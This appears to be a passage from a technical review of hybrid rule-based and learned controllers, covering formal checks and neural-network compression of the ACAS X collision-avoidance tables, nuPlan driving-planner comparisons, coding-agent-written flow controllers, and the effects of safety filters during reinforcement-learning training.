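The program checked the table without the online scores, its hand-set corrections, because including them would have made an already huge calculation several orders of magnitude larger. This is the most important omission for a hybrid controller. Near the ground, for example, a correction might change a safe order to descend into a different order that fails the rule. The results therefore do not cover the advice pilots receive when an online score changes the outcome.

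### Three ways to build the rules in

Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of using the proved rules inside ACAS X with its developers.

The first is to change the reward so that any advisory that fails the rule receives a prohibitive penalty during optimisation. The finished table would then tend to avoid such advisories. The designers would have to decide how large to make the penalty.

Alternatively, an action filter could check the final advisory and replace it if it fails. This option gives the strongest guarantee, because the proof covers whatever the table recommends, as long as the model's assumptions hold. It requires an extra component in the aircraft and a default action for the billions of grid points at which no advisory passes.

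The rules could also be added as another online score. This would be the easiest option to install, since ACAS X already adds such scores routinely. But a larger correction for being close to the ground could outweigh the new score, and the system would then still issue an unproved advisory. Jeannin and colleagues left the size of the score and its interaction with the others for later study.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

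The table for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, takes about two gigabytes even in reduced form, which is too much for many flight computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores in 2.4 megabytes. These networks are learned value functions, and their approximation errors add to any errors in the table.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained two networks on part of a similar table. The smaller network matched the table's advisory at 96.87% of the entries and the larger one at 98.54%. On a table of 860,672 entries, the larger network's error rate would mean about 12,600 wrong advisories.

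One proposal is to round every measurement to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. The network then has only 860,672 possible inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them in less than a second. The results answer any question about what the network recommends in a given state, such as whether it always orders a left turn when an intruder approaches from a certain direction. They are not enough to determine whether the aircraft collide, because that depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them.

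### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended the rounding method to closed loop. The 45 networks they tested command left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, instead of climbs and descents. To make the task as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at a constant speed.

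The method works backward from collisions. It divides all possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the last advisory. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks on rounded versions of those states. It keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision, then repeats the step from those states. If a chain reaches back to a moment when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the networks have steered a normal encounter into a collision. If every chain ends before that point, the system with rounded inputs is safe.

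The program found such chains in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then simulated the flights again from the same starting states, using the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the equipped aircraft was slow and turned too late. In another, it was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path.

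In a third case, the networks themselves may have caused the collision. A few seconds before it, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but a network receives them as opposite extremes. Because the test covered only the networks, it cannot show which of the collisions the original table would also have caused.

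Random simulation can easily miss some of these failures. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there were 0.07 collisions on average per 1.5 million simulated encounters, so most batches of that size would contain none.

Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case, in which the equipped aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million groups of states. They again found a collision at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, not to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once per second, although two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second.

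### Proving a network against the same rules

The safe regions from 2015 do not depend on any particular table, so Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) could also use them to test networks in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their method, VerSAILLE, takes a rule already proved safe for every controller that obeys it and turns it into a formula stating which outputs the network may give in each state. If the network satisfies the formula in every state that the proof covers, the proof applies to the network too, for flights of any length. VerSAILLE checks before flight whether the network can ever break the rule, whereas an action filter enforces the rule during flight.

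The formula is hard to check because the fast programs that analyse neural networks accept only linear conditions, and the formula contains squares and products to describe curved braking and climbing paths. A second method, Mosaic, splits the input space into pieces and replaces each curve with straight-line bounds. It passes the pieces to an existing program and then tests every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. Mosaic therefore covers continuous ranges of altitude, speed and time instead of grid points.

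Teuber and colleagues applied it to an open-source set of neural networks for vertical advice, each with 270 neurons. The previous advisory determines which network runs. They tested eight of the networks, with an intruder aircraft in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 |
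| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one unsafe case, the network orders a descent after the pilot has been told to climb, leading to a near-collision six seconds later. The number of regions does not measure how likely such a case is, because regions vary widely in size.

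The two positive results are narrow. A partial search also found counterexamples for both of those networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict", so a network that gives no warning when it should can still pass. The eight cases also exclude the network that runs when no advisory is in force, which has to give the first warning.

### Storing every mistake

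A separate component could instead correct the networks' errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026 by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes such a design, called a Safety Net. The group trained networks on two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network got it wrong. In use, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks it up among the stored exceptions. It runs the network only if it finds no entry.

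| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combination agrees with the original table at every grid point by construction, however poor the networks are. A worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this helps with certification, because European guidance calls for evidence over the whole range of operation, which testing a sample cannot provide.

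The memory savings are less convincing because they are measured against the four gibibytes that the real ACAS X would need, and the simplified tables are much smaller. For example, the table for turns fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. The vertical table has about 36.5 million grid points and nine possible advisories, so a plain list with one byte per point would give the same advice in about 35 MiB. The equivalent list for turns would need about 2 MiB. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, in which case the network would save some memory compared with the plain list.

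The design also discards the scores. The networks learn only which advisory scores best, which made them more accurate. But the real ACAS X adjusts its scores in flight, and a hand-set correction for nearness to the ground makes no sense when the output no longer measures long-run reward. A Safety Net for the real system would have to store the scores as well, or apply such rules afterwards as a filter.

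### Between the grid points, and beyond the table

Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The original ACAS X interpolates scores between points, so it can issue an advisory that none of the surrounding points recommends. Suppose that climbing, levelling off and descending score −1, −4 and −9 at one point, and −9, −4 and −1 at the next. The table recommends climbing at the first point and descending at the second. Halfway between them, the interpolated scores are −5, −4 and −5, so the system orders the aircraft to level off. Checking the recommendations at the two points would not test that order. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

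Rounding prevents such surprises because the system can then give only the advice stored for a grid point, but that advice was chosen for a slightly different state. In the Safety Net for turns, the direction to the intruder has steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's assumed position sideways by about 1,570 feet, three times the horizontal limit for a near-collision. Damour and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier Safety Net by checking whole boxes of states instead of single points, though only for fixed speeds and for aircraft at the same altitude.

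Bak and Tran's closed-loop method could fill part of this gap. It tracks the true positions of the aircraft while the networks receive rounded ones, so it accounts for rounding error. A Safety Net already rounds its inputs, which makes it a good candidate for this check.

A more basic limit of full agreement with the table is that the table can be wrong. A Safety Net built from the 2015 table would reproduce the order not to climb that caused a near-collision. If the network recommended something safer at that point, the system would treat the recommendation as an error and store the dangerous order as the correction. Designers would have to check the table against proved rules and repair it before using it as the standard for a network.

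### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

Regulators now permit ACAS X, but adoption is at an early stage. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, reported for the FAA that US operating rules already allowed the airliner version, ACAS Xa. As of September 2023, the agency had neither certified any ACAS Xa equipment nor received an application. It had stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. European law has since changed to let larger aircraft carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS II, according to FlightGlobal.

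According to a commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS X is already in US airspace. But widespread use was still only a proposal in early 2026, when FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* described a US bill that would make the FAA draw up a plan for it. Lawmakers drafted the bill after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in January 2025. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree on ADS-B In requirement* (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 they agreed in principle to require equipment that receives other aircraft's positions, but Congress had yet to approve the agreement. For uncrewed aircraft, Reliable Robotics has completed FAA flight tests of a system built around ACAS X, and AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* says the results will help shape future standards.

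The Potomac collision also involved a type of hand-set rule that the table comparison leaves out. At low altitude, both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress instructions to manoeuvre. The FAA's programme manager told investigators that either system, with its current limits, would have alerted the airliner's crew to the traffic but not told them how to avoid it. A better score table would not have changed that, because the altitude limit blocks the instruction regardless of the table's scores.

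## Simulation experiments that compare rules, learning and both

Researchers could check the ACAS X table entry by entry, but they cannot list every situation a car may meet in city traffic, so they test controllers on a sample of simulated scenarios. A full comparison tests rules alone, learning alone and the hybrid, but many published experiments leave out at least one of these or include only a weak version of it.

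### Rules ahead of learning in 2023

nuPlan is a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. It tests planners, which repeatedly propose a path and speed for the next few seconds, while a simple tracking controller keeps the simulated car on that path. Each run lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions of all other road users, so it never has to interpret camera images.

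Each run receives a score from 0 to 100, which is a weighted average of progress, comfort, time to collision and compliance with the speed limit. An at-fault collision or leaving the road usually reduces the score to zero. In reactive tests, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula introduced earlier. In non-reactive tests, they repeat their recorded movements.

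*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, a set now called Val14. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches what the human driver did, and the plan never moves the car.

| Planner | Type | Reactive | Non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
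| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned correction | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Even the IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, drove better than the three learned planners. PDM-Closed improves on it by running the IDM at five target speeds on each of three paths, one along the centre of the lane and one a metre to either side. It simulates the 15 resulting plans for four seconds, scores them and picks the best. If even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's own, an advantage it would not have on a real road.

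The learned planners had mostly trained by predicting what human drivers would do next. A planner can predict well and still drive badly, because its small errors move the car into situations that aren't in the recordings it trained on.

These planners are learned policies and contain no learned value function. In the nuPlan hybrids below, the learned part proposes paths and a hand-written function scores them. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a learned function does the scoring and rules catch its mistakes. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about learned value functions.

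### A learned correction with almost no effect

PDM-Hybrid uses residual learning, which adds a network's output to that of a hand-written controller. Its network shifts only the points of PDM-Closed's path that are more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's tracking controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the correction barely affects how the car drives. The correction doubled the open-loop score, which helped an early version win the 2023 nuPlan challenge, where both open-loop and closed-loop scores counted.

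In later tests, the correction again made little difference to the driving. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) list seven pairs of closed-loop scores for PDM-Closed with and without the correction, and the differences range from −0.35 to +0.88 points.

Dauner and colleagues had good reason to keep the correction out of the first two seconds of the path. A similar network that planned the whole path by itself scored only 54 in reactive traffic, so letting the correction change those seconds could have made the driving worse.

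A tightly limited correction also can't fix a rule that chooses the wrong manoeuvre. If a van is parked in the lane, PDM-Closed stops behind it, because all of its plans stay within a metre of the lane's centre. Passing the van might take a sideways shift of three metres, so a correction limited to half a metre leaves the car stuck. Raising the limit to three metres would also let the network steer into oncoming traffic. Instead, the learned part can propose a complete path, to be checked against the rule's path.

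### Switching between rules and learning

Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, combined PDM-Closed with a diffusion model, a network that generates varied driving paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. A hand-written function scores the paths from both planners, and two thresholds sort each planner's best score into excellent, ordinary or poor. The switch then works as follows:

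- If only one planner's score is poor, the other planner drives.
- If both scores are poor, the learned planner drives and keeps looking for a way out.
- If neither score is poor, the planner with the better running record drives. A planner's record improves when its score is above the threshold for excellent and worsens when it is below.
- If the rules score excellent several times in a row, they take back control.
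- If the learned planner scores poorly several times in a row, the system treats the car as trapped and uses the learned planner to search for an escape.

In one ordinary scenario the learned planner was active 7% of the time, compared with 43% in a scenario that required overtaking.

Fan and colleagues then ran each planner without the other on interPlan, a set of unusual scenarios built on nuPlan.

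| Scenario | Rules alone | Learning alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 79 | 72 |
| Accident zone | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Jaywalkers | 29 | 44 | 47 |
| Edging past an obstacle | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| Overtaking | 9 | 74 | 78 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 59 | 64 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 63 | 57 | 63 |
| All scenarios | 40 | 62 | 64 |

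The rules fail at overtaking and in accident zones because PDM-Closed can't change lanes. In this table the rules also do much worse than learning with jaywalkers, although Fan and colleagues conclude that learning struggles with them. Their conclusion fits a different learned planner, Diffusion-ES, which scored 13 with jaywalkers in a separate comparison. PDM-Closed scored 48 there, 19 points more than the rules-only version in this table.

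Adding learning to the rules raised the score by 24 points, but adding the rules to learning raised it by only 2, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In another table of the study, the hybrid trained on the same data scored 65 instead of 64. Changing the network's width had a larger effect, with the hybrid's score falling to 53 when the width was halved and to 56 when it was doubled.

The learning-only version also uses rules. A hand-written function chooses among its paths, and the design averages the best learned path with the best rule-based one. The 2 points therefore measure the benefit of switching to PDM-Closed, and the rules' full contribution could be larger.

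Fan and colleagues used the same switch with two other learned planners, Pluto and PlanTF. The table shows reactive scores. Test14-random is another set of ordinary scenarios, and Test14-hard is a set of difficult ones.

| Learned planner | Test | Rules alone | Learning alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto | Val14 | 92 | 78 | 79 |
| Pluto | Test14-random | 91 | 78 | 88 |
| Pluto | Test14-hard | 75 | 60 | 81 |
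| Pluto | interPlan | 42 | 48 | 49 |
| PlanTF | Val14 | 92 | 77 | 78 |
| PlanTF | Test14-random | 91 | 80 | 86 |
| PlanTF | Test14-hard | 75 | 61 | 80 |
| PlanTF | interPlan | 42 | 33 | 40 |

The hybrids always scored higher than their learned part, but the rules alone scored higher than the hybrids in five of the eight rows. On Val14 the rules were 13 or 14 points ahead. SAH-Drive with its own diffusion model came closer there, scoring 90 against the rules' 92. Adding these learned planners to PDM-Closed would have made ordinary driving worse.

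The hybrids' clearest win is on Test14-hard, partly because of how its scenarios were chosen. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, notes that the set consists of scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed. Look's hand-written planner scored 79.3 on it by generating many smooth paths around the route and picking the collision-free path with the lowest penalty. Against that planner, the three hybrids' lead shrinks from 5–8 points to 1–4.

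### Two strong planners and a shared safety check

Mosaic combines PDM-Closed with a stronger learned planner, FlowDrive\*. At each step, a safety check rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A hand-written function then picks the better of the remaining plans. If neither plan passes, the car makes an emergency stop.

Le Large and colleagues tested the planners on Val14 separately and together. The score is for reactive traffic.

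| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Runs scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original safety check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, original safety check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed, shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\*, shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners, shared check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The reduction in collisions comes from the shared check, because either planner alone does about as well with it as the two do together. Harder braking may explain part of the improvement. The original checks worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at 4.05 metres per second squared, while the shared check works at all speeds and brakes at 8. At the higher braking rate, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in 6 metres instead of 12. The experiment changed the speed range and the braking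 rate together, so it can't separate their effects.

Adding a second planner raises the score of FlowDrive\* with the shared check by 0.8 points. Six fewer runs score zero, which alone would raise the average by about half a point. When Le Large and colleagues varied the weights in the scoring function, the hybrid's score stayed between 93.85 and 94.18, ahead of both planners, although the weights used in the main test were the best of those tried.

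In four of the 14 scenario types, the hybrid did worse than the better of its two planners. Le Large and colleagues attribute this to occasional switches to the weaker planner. That doesn't fully explain the result for following another vehicle, where the hybrid scored 92.7, below both planners (94.5 and 95.1). Switching between two good plans may itself have caused harm, as in the earlier example of two stable controllers. But there were only 15 vehicle-following scenarios, so a single failed run could account for the difference.

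The gain was larger on interPlan, with ten scenarios of each type. PDM-Closed scored 42.7, FlowDrive\* 44.1 and the hybrid 54.1. Picking the better planner for each scenario type would have given about 49.6. Most of the hybrid's gain over that score comes from scenarios with crashed cars in the road, where both planners scored zero and the hybrid scored 29.8. Because the hybrid chooses again at every step, it can use one planner to start a manoeuvre and the other to finish it.

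The learning-only arm again contains rules, because FlowDrive\* is a version of FlowDrive with hand-written post-processing. The purely learned FlowDrive scored 85.4 on Val14, well below PDM-Closed's 92.1.

Other purely learned planners have nearly closed that gap. The best planner in *CaRL* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning, scored 90.6 in reactive traffic. GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation, scored 93.8, 0.4 below Mosaic, but the learned planner in *CarPLAN* (2026) scored 84.6. The 2023 result no longer supports a general claim that rule-based planners drive better than learned ones on this test. Mosaic's small lead over GIGAFLOW also does not show whether adding rules to GIGAFLOW would improve it.

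### How the simulated traffic changes the ranking

In reactive nuPlan tests, the other cars follow the same model that PDM-Closed uses to build its plans. To see how much this matters, Peng and colleagues replaced that traffic model with a diffusion model trained on recorded driving. It controls the cars most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Ordinary, IDM traffic | Ordinary, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
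|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Both of these learned planners beat the rules on the hard scenarios, reversing the ranking, but the rules keep a small lead on ordinary ones. The planners are unchanged, so the traffic model alone determines which approach wins on the hard scenarios.

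Peng and colleagues consider the learned traffic the fairer test because it is more like real traffic. For example, its cars can edge around an obstacle or yield at a junction, while IDM cars stay in the centre of their lane. But the recorded human drive gains 17 or 18 points in the learned traffic, which suggests that this traffic may also favour cars that imitate the recorded driver.

The scoring can create a similar bias. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that parts of the score depend on how closely the car follows the recorded drive. This penalises planners that don't imitate human drivers, even when they drive well. PDM-Closed may therefore gain from the IDM traffic and lose from the scoring, and its published score doesn't show the size of either effect.

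### Textbook planners with imperfect perception

nuPlan gives every planner nearly perfect information about its surroundings. Look removed this advantage by using UniAD, a neural network that turns camera images into a driving plan. He kept its perception unchanged and replaced only its learned planner with each of 16 hand-written ones. The test had 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images and inserts extra cars into reconstructed real drives.

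UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the hand-written planners did better and seven did worse. The best one, which scored 41.8, searches for a drivable path around fixed obstacles, then optimises the car's movement over the next three seconds. Look copied its settings from another dataset without tuning them for HUGSIM.

The improvement was largest when the inserted car was stationary. UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best hand-written planner hit it in 13. When another car steered deliberately at the tested car, the hand-written planner scored 12.9 and UniAD's 13.9. The hand-written planner relies on UniAD's forecasts, which do not include the other car's turn.

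Look's results limit what simple switching could achieve, although he did not test a hybrid. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best hand-written planner also hit one in 131 of them. A hybrid that chose one of the two planners for each whole run could therefore have avoided at most 51 of the 182 crashes. Switching during a run might do better, as it did with the crashed cars in Mosaic. Look did not repeat the test with the cars' true positions, so he can't tell how many of the 131 shared failures were caused by perception errors.

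### Rules written by coding agents

How well the rules perform in a comparison depends on the effort put into writing them. AI coding agents can now write and test many candidate rules, which makes a strong rules-only controller easier to produce. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, tested this approach on 13 simulated flow-control tasks, such as using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder.

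Garnier and colleagues had agents write short control programs, run them in a simulator, study the results and revise the programs. The agents could not use neural networks or hidden information from the simulator. Each agent had the same number of simulation steps as the reinforcement learning method it competed with. The researchers then compared the best program for each task with the best of three reinforcement learning methods. The programs won on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three.

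One winning program reduced drag in a turbulent channel by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best learned controller. Another uses five jets to control waves in a thin falling film of liquid. It measures the shape of the wave upstream of each jet, waits 11 control steps for the wave to arrive, and then pushes against it. The agent found that this delay was needed without being told.

The cylinder task tested whether controllers remained stable for longer than their training runs, which lasted 80 steps. Over 80 steps, the agent's program scored −0.12 and soft actor-critic (SAC), the method used earlier for vehicle charging, scored 0.0005. Garnier and colleagues then ran the controllers for 400 steps. A controller trained with another method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), became unstable soon after step 80, but the agent's program and the SAC controller remained stable. The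 program therefore had a stability advantage over the PPO controller, not over learned controllers in general.

The programs were also sensitive to new conditions. When the flow around the cylinder became harder to control, the unchanged program scored −0.62, and further search by the agent raised the score to 0.24. In a heated-fluid task, however, the agents' newly written programs performed almost as well with 48 measurements as with 192, while a learned controller gradually got worse as the number fell. With only 12 measurements, both performed worse.

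Scores also depended on the choice of agent. On seven of the tasks, the average normalised score was 1.13 for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, 0.98 for Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. An experimenter who used only Gemini 3 Pro would have had a much weaker rules-only controller.

Some of these programs are also hard to classify as either rules or learning. The cylinder program multiplies its sensor readings by a list of weights labeled as learned in its pseudocode. A person can read the program but can't easily say why each weight has its value.

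This study did not include a hybrid, but its results make the test harder for future hybrids. A hybrid that beats a quickly written rule might not beat a rule that an agent has refined over thousands of simulation steps.

### A comparator that reverses the result

A hybrid can also look good because the experimenter compares it with a weak learned controller. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from CartPole, the pole-balancing task used in the blending experiments. The score is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500.

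Liu trained eight neural networks and extracted rules from records of their choices. The method divides the possible states into 256 cells. If a network chose the same action in a cell at least eight times and at least 70% of the time, that action becomes a rule for the cell. The combined controller follows the matching rule with the highest percentage. If no rule matches, it averages the eight networks' outputs. The rules come from the networks and are not hand-written, so the experiment does not test whether human knowledge corrects a network's mistakes.

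All controllers faced the same 100 starting states.

| Compared with | Its score | Advantage of the combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Worst network | 131 | +75 |
| Network with the best training score | 164 | +42 |
| Average over the eight networks | 331 | −125 |
| Median network | 359 | −153 |
| Best network in the test | 500 | −294 |
| Average of the networks' outputs | 500 | −294 |

The combined rules scored 206. Liu mainly compares them with the network that had the best training score, and finds an advantage of 42 points (95% interval 24 to 62). The interval accounts only for variation between starting states, not for the choice of network, which changes the result far more.

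Picking the best network after seeing the test results is normally unfair, because its score could be due to luck. In this case, four of the eight networks reached the maximum score, so a separate set of trial runs would very probably have identified one of them. The networks' average and median scores, which don't depend on picking a network, were also higher than the combined rules' score. Liu discloses these comparisons and calls the 42-point advantage exploratory.

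In a second task, the controller swings up a two-link arm. All eight networks scored −500, the worst possible result, and the combined rules scored −443. In a control experiment, choosing at random among the matching rules scored −187, so the method for ranking the rules was making things worse. Comparing the rules only with the networks would not have revealed this problem, because the combined rules scored higher.

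Liu traced the problem to how the rules were collected. During training the networks sometimes chose actions at random to explore, but in the test they always took their preferred action. When Liu extracted the rules from preferred actions instead, the ranked rules scored −142 and random selection scored −234. Without the comparison with random selection, the original improvement of 57 points would have hidden this mistake.

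### What the simulations leave out

The 1,118 scenarios in Val14 are a selection of 14 types, not a random sample of normal traffic, so collision counts from this test can't be converted into a rate per kilometre on real roads. They also amount to less than five hours of driving. Even with random sampling, a planner that had no collisions in that time could have a true rate as high as one every hour and a half, at 95% confidence.

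Many of the remaining collisions are also poor evidence about the planners. Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 in the full Mosaic test. In five, the simulation began during or just before an unavoidable collision. Another five involved false or unstable detections that nuPlan treated as real objects, and in two the scoring assigned fault to the wrong vehicle. Only four reflected limits of the system, such as its assumption that other road users keep a constant speed and direction. With so few informative cases, the test can hardly distinguish one safe planner from another.

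Simulation experiments mostly leave out errors that affect both parts of a hybrid. In nuPlan, the rules and the learned planner receive the same nearly correct positions, so the tests don't cover cases where a blinded camera gives both of them wrong positions. HUGSIM includes perception errors, but it inserts only cars, and its score doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also notes that reactive cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sometimes respond unnaturally.

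Short runs can also miss failures that develop slowly. In the flow-control study, the PPO controller became unstable only after the 80 steps it had been trained on. nuPlan stops each run after 15 seconds, so a hybrid that would become unstable after 20 seconds of repeated switching could still get a high score.

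## Experiments in which the rules are present during training

In most of the simulation experiments above, the rules were applied to the learned part only after training. An action filter can also run during training, which stops a robot from wrecking itself while it learns. But the learned controller is then never trained on the failures that the filter prevents. It may learn to act safely or to rely on the filter, and switching the filter off after training shows which it has learned.

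### What a silent correction teaches

In the first car-following example, holding speed had a true Q-value of −2.97 and gentle braking −1.19. Suppose a filter forbids holding speed while the car is closing in, and brakes gently instead. After each step, the training program stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. The designer must decide whether to store the action the controller proposed or the one the car executed.

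If the program stores the proposed action, it records the results of braking under "holding speed". Holding speed therefore gets a Q-value of −1.19, the same as braking. This is correct while the filter is on, because both proposals lead to braking. But since the two values are equal, the controller may hold its speed without the filter and lose 1.78.

If the program stores the executed action, the Q-values describe the actions' true effects, which is why Bista recommends doing this when training a value function. But the data then never includes holding speed, so if the network wrongly estimates its value as −0.9, nothing corrects the error and the controller keeps proposing it. Bootstrapping can also carry the error into the values of earlier states, unless the program applies the filter when it picks the best next action.

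With continuous actions, silent corrections can harm performance even while the filter is on. Suppose the filter caps acceleration at 0.5 metres per second squared. Proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many methods improve a policy by following the slope of the value function, but the slope is zero across these proposals. A policy that proposes 2 therefore gets no signal to propose less, even if the best action is to brake.

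Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. Without the filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe, after 50 updates. With the filter, its proposals never entered the permitted set. They add that an inaccurate value function can reduce the problem, because its errors may give the flat region a slope.

### Switching the filter off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to measure this reliance. "Run time assurance" is their term for filters and fallback controllers. They used three simulated tasks, two learning methods and four types of filter, with ten training runs for each combination. They compared five ways of training:

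- no filter
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a constraint
- a filter
- a filter, with a penalty for each intervention
- a filter, with the executed action stored in place of the proposed one

They then tested every controller 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and falls as the spacecraft approaches. The table shows docking success for controllers trained with PPO, which the flow-control study also used. Both types of filter switch to a fallback when the spacecraft is about to leave the safe region. One type computes that region in advance, and the other simulates the fallback at each step.

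| Task and filter | Penalty in training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulated fallback | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, simulated fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulated fallback | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulated fallback | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, precomputed region | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, precomputed region | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes come to rely on the filter, depending partly on the random seed. They found no such reliance when they made the same comparison on the easier task of balancing a pendulum.

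The success rates understate the problem. With the precomputed region and no penalty, success fell by only two percentage points when the filter was off, but the controllers broke the speed limit on an average of 155 steps in episodes that lasted 230 steps. Controllers trained with both the filter and the penalty broke it about once in 703 steps. Those trained with the penalty alone broke it about as rarely, once in 759 steps, but docked in only 68% of attempts. In this task, the controllers learned to obey the limit from the penalty, and the filter seems to have helped them learn to dock.

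Storing the executed action was the worst choice for PPO. None of the resulting controllers docked in the 2D task with the precomputed region, even with the filter on. On the pendulum task, they lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that constant corrections prevented exploration. PPO is also designed to learn from actions its own policy chose, not from the filter's substitutes. Bista's advice therefore suits methods that can learn from another controller's actions, such as soft actor-critic, which did well on the pendulum task whichever action was stored.

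### A larger penalty, and a drone that flies without its filter

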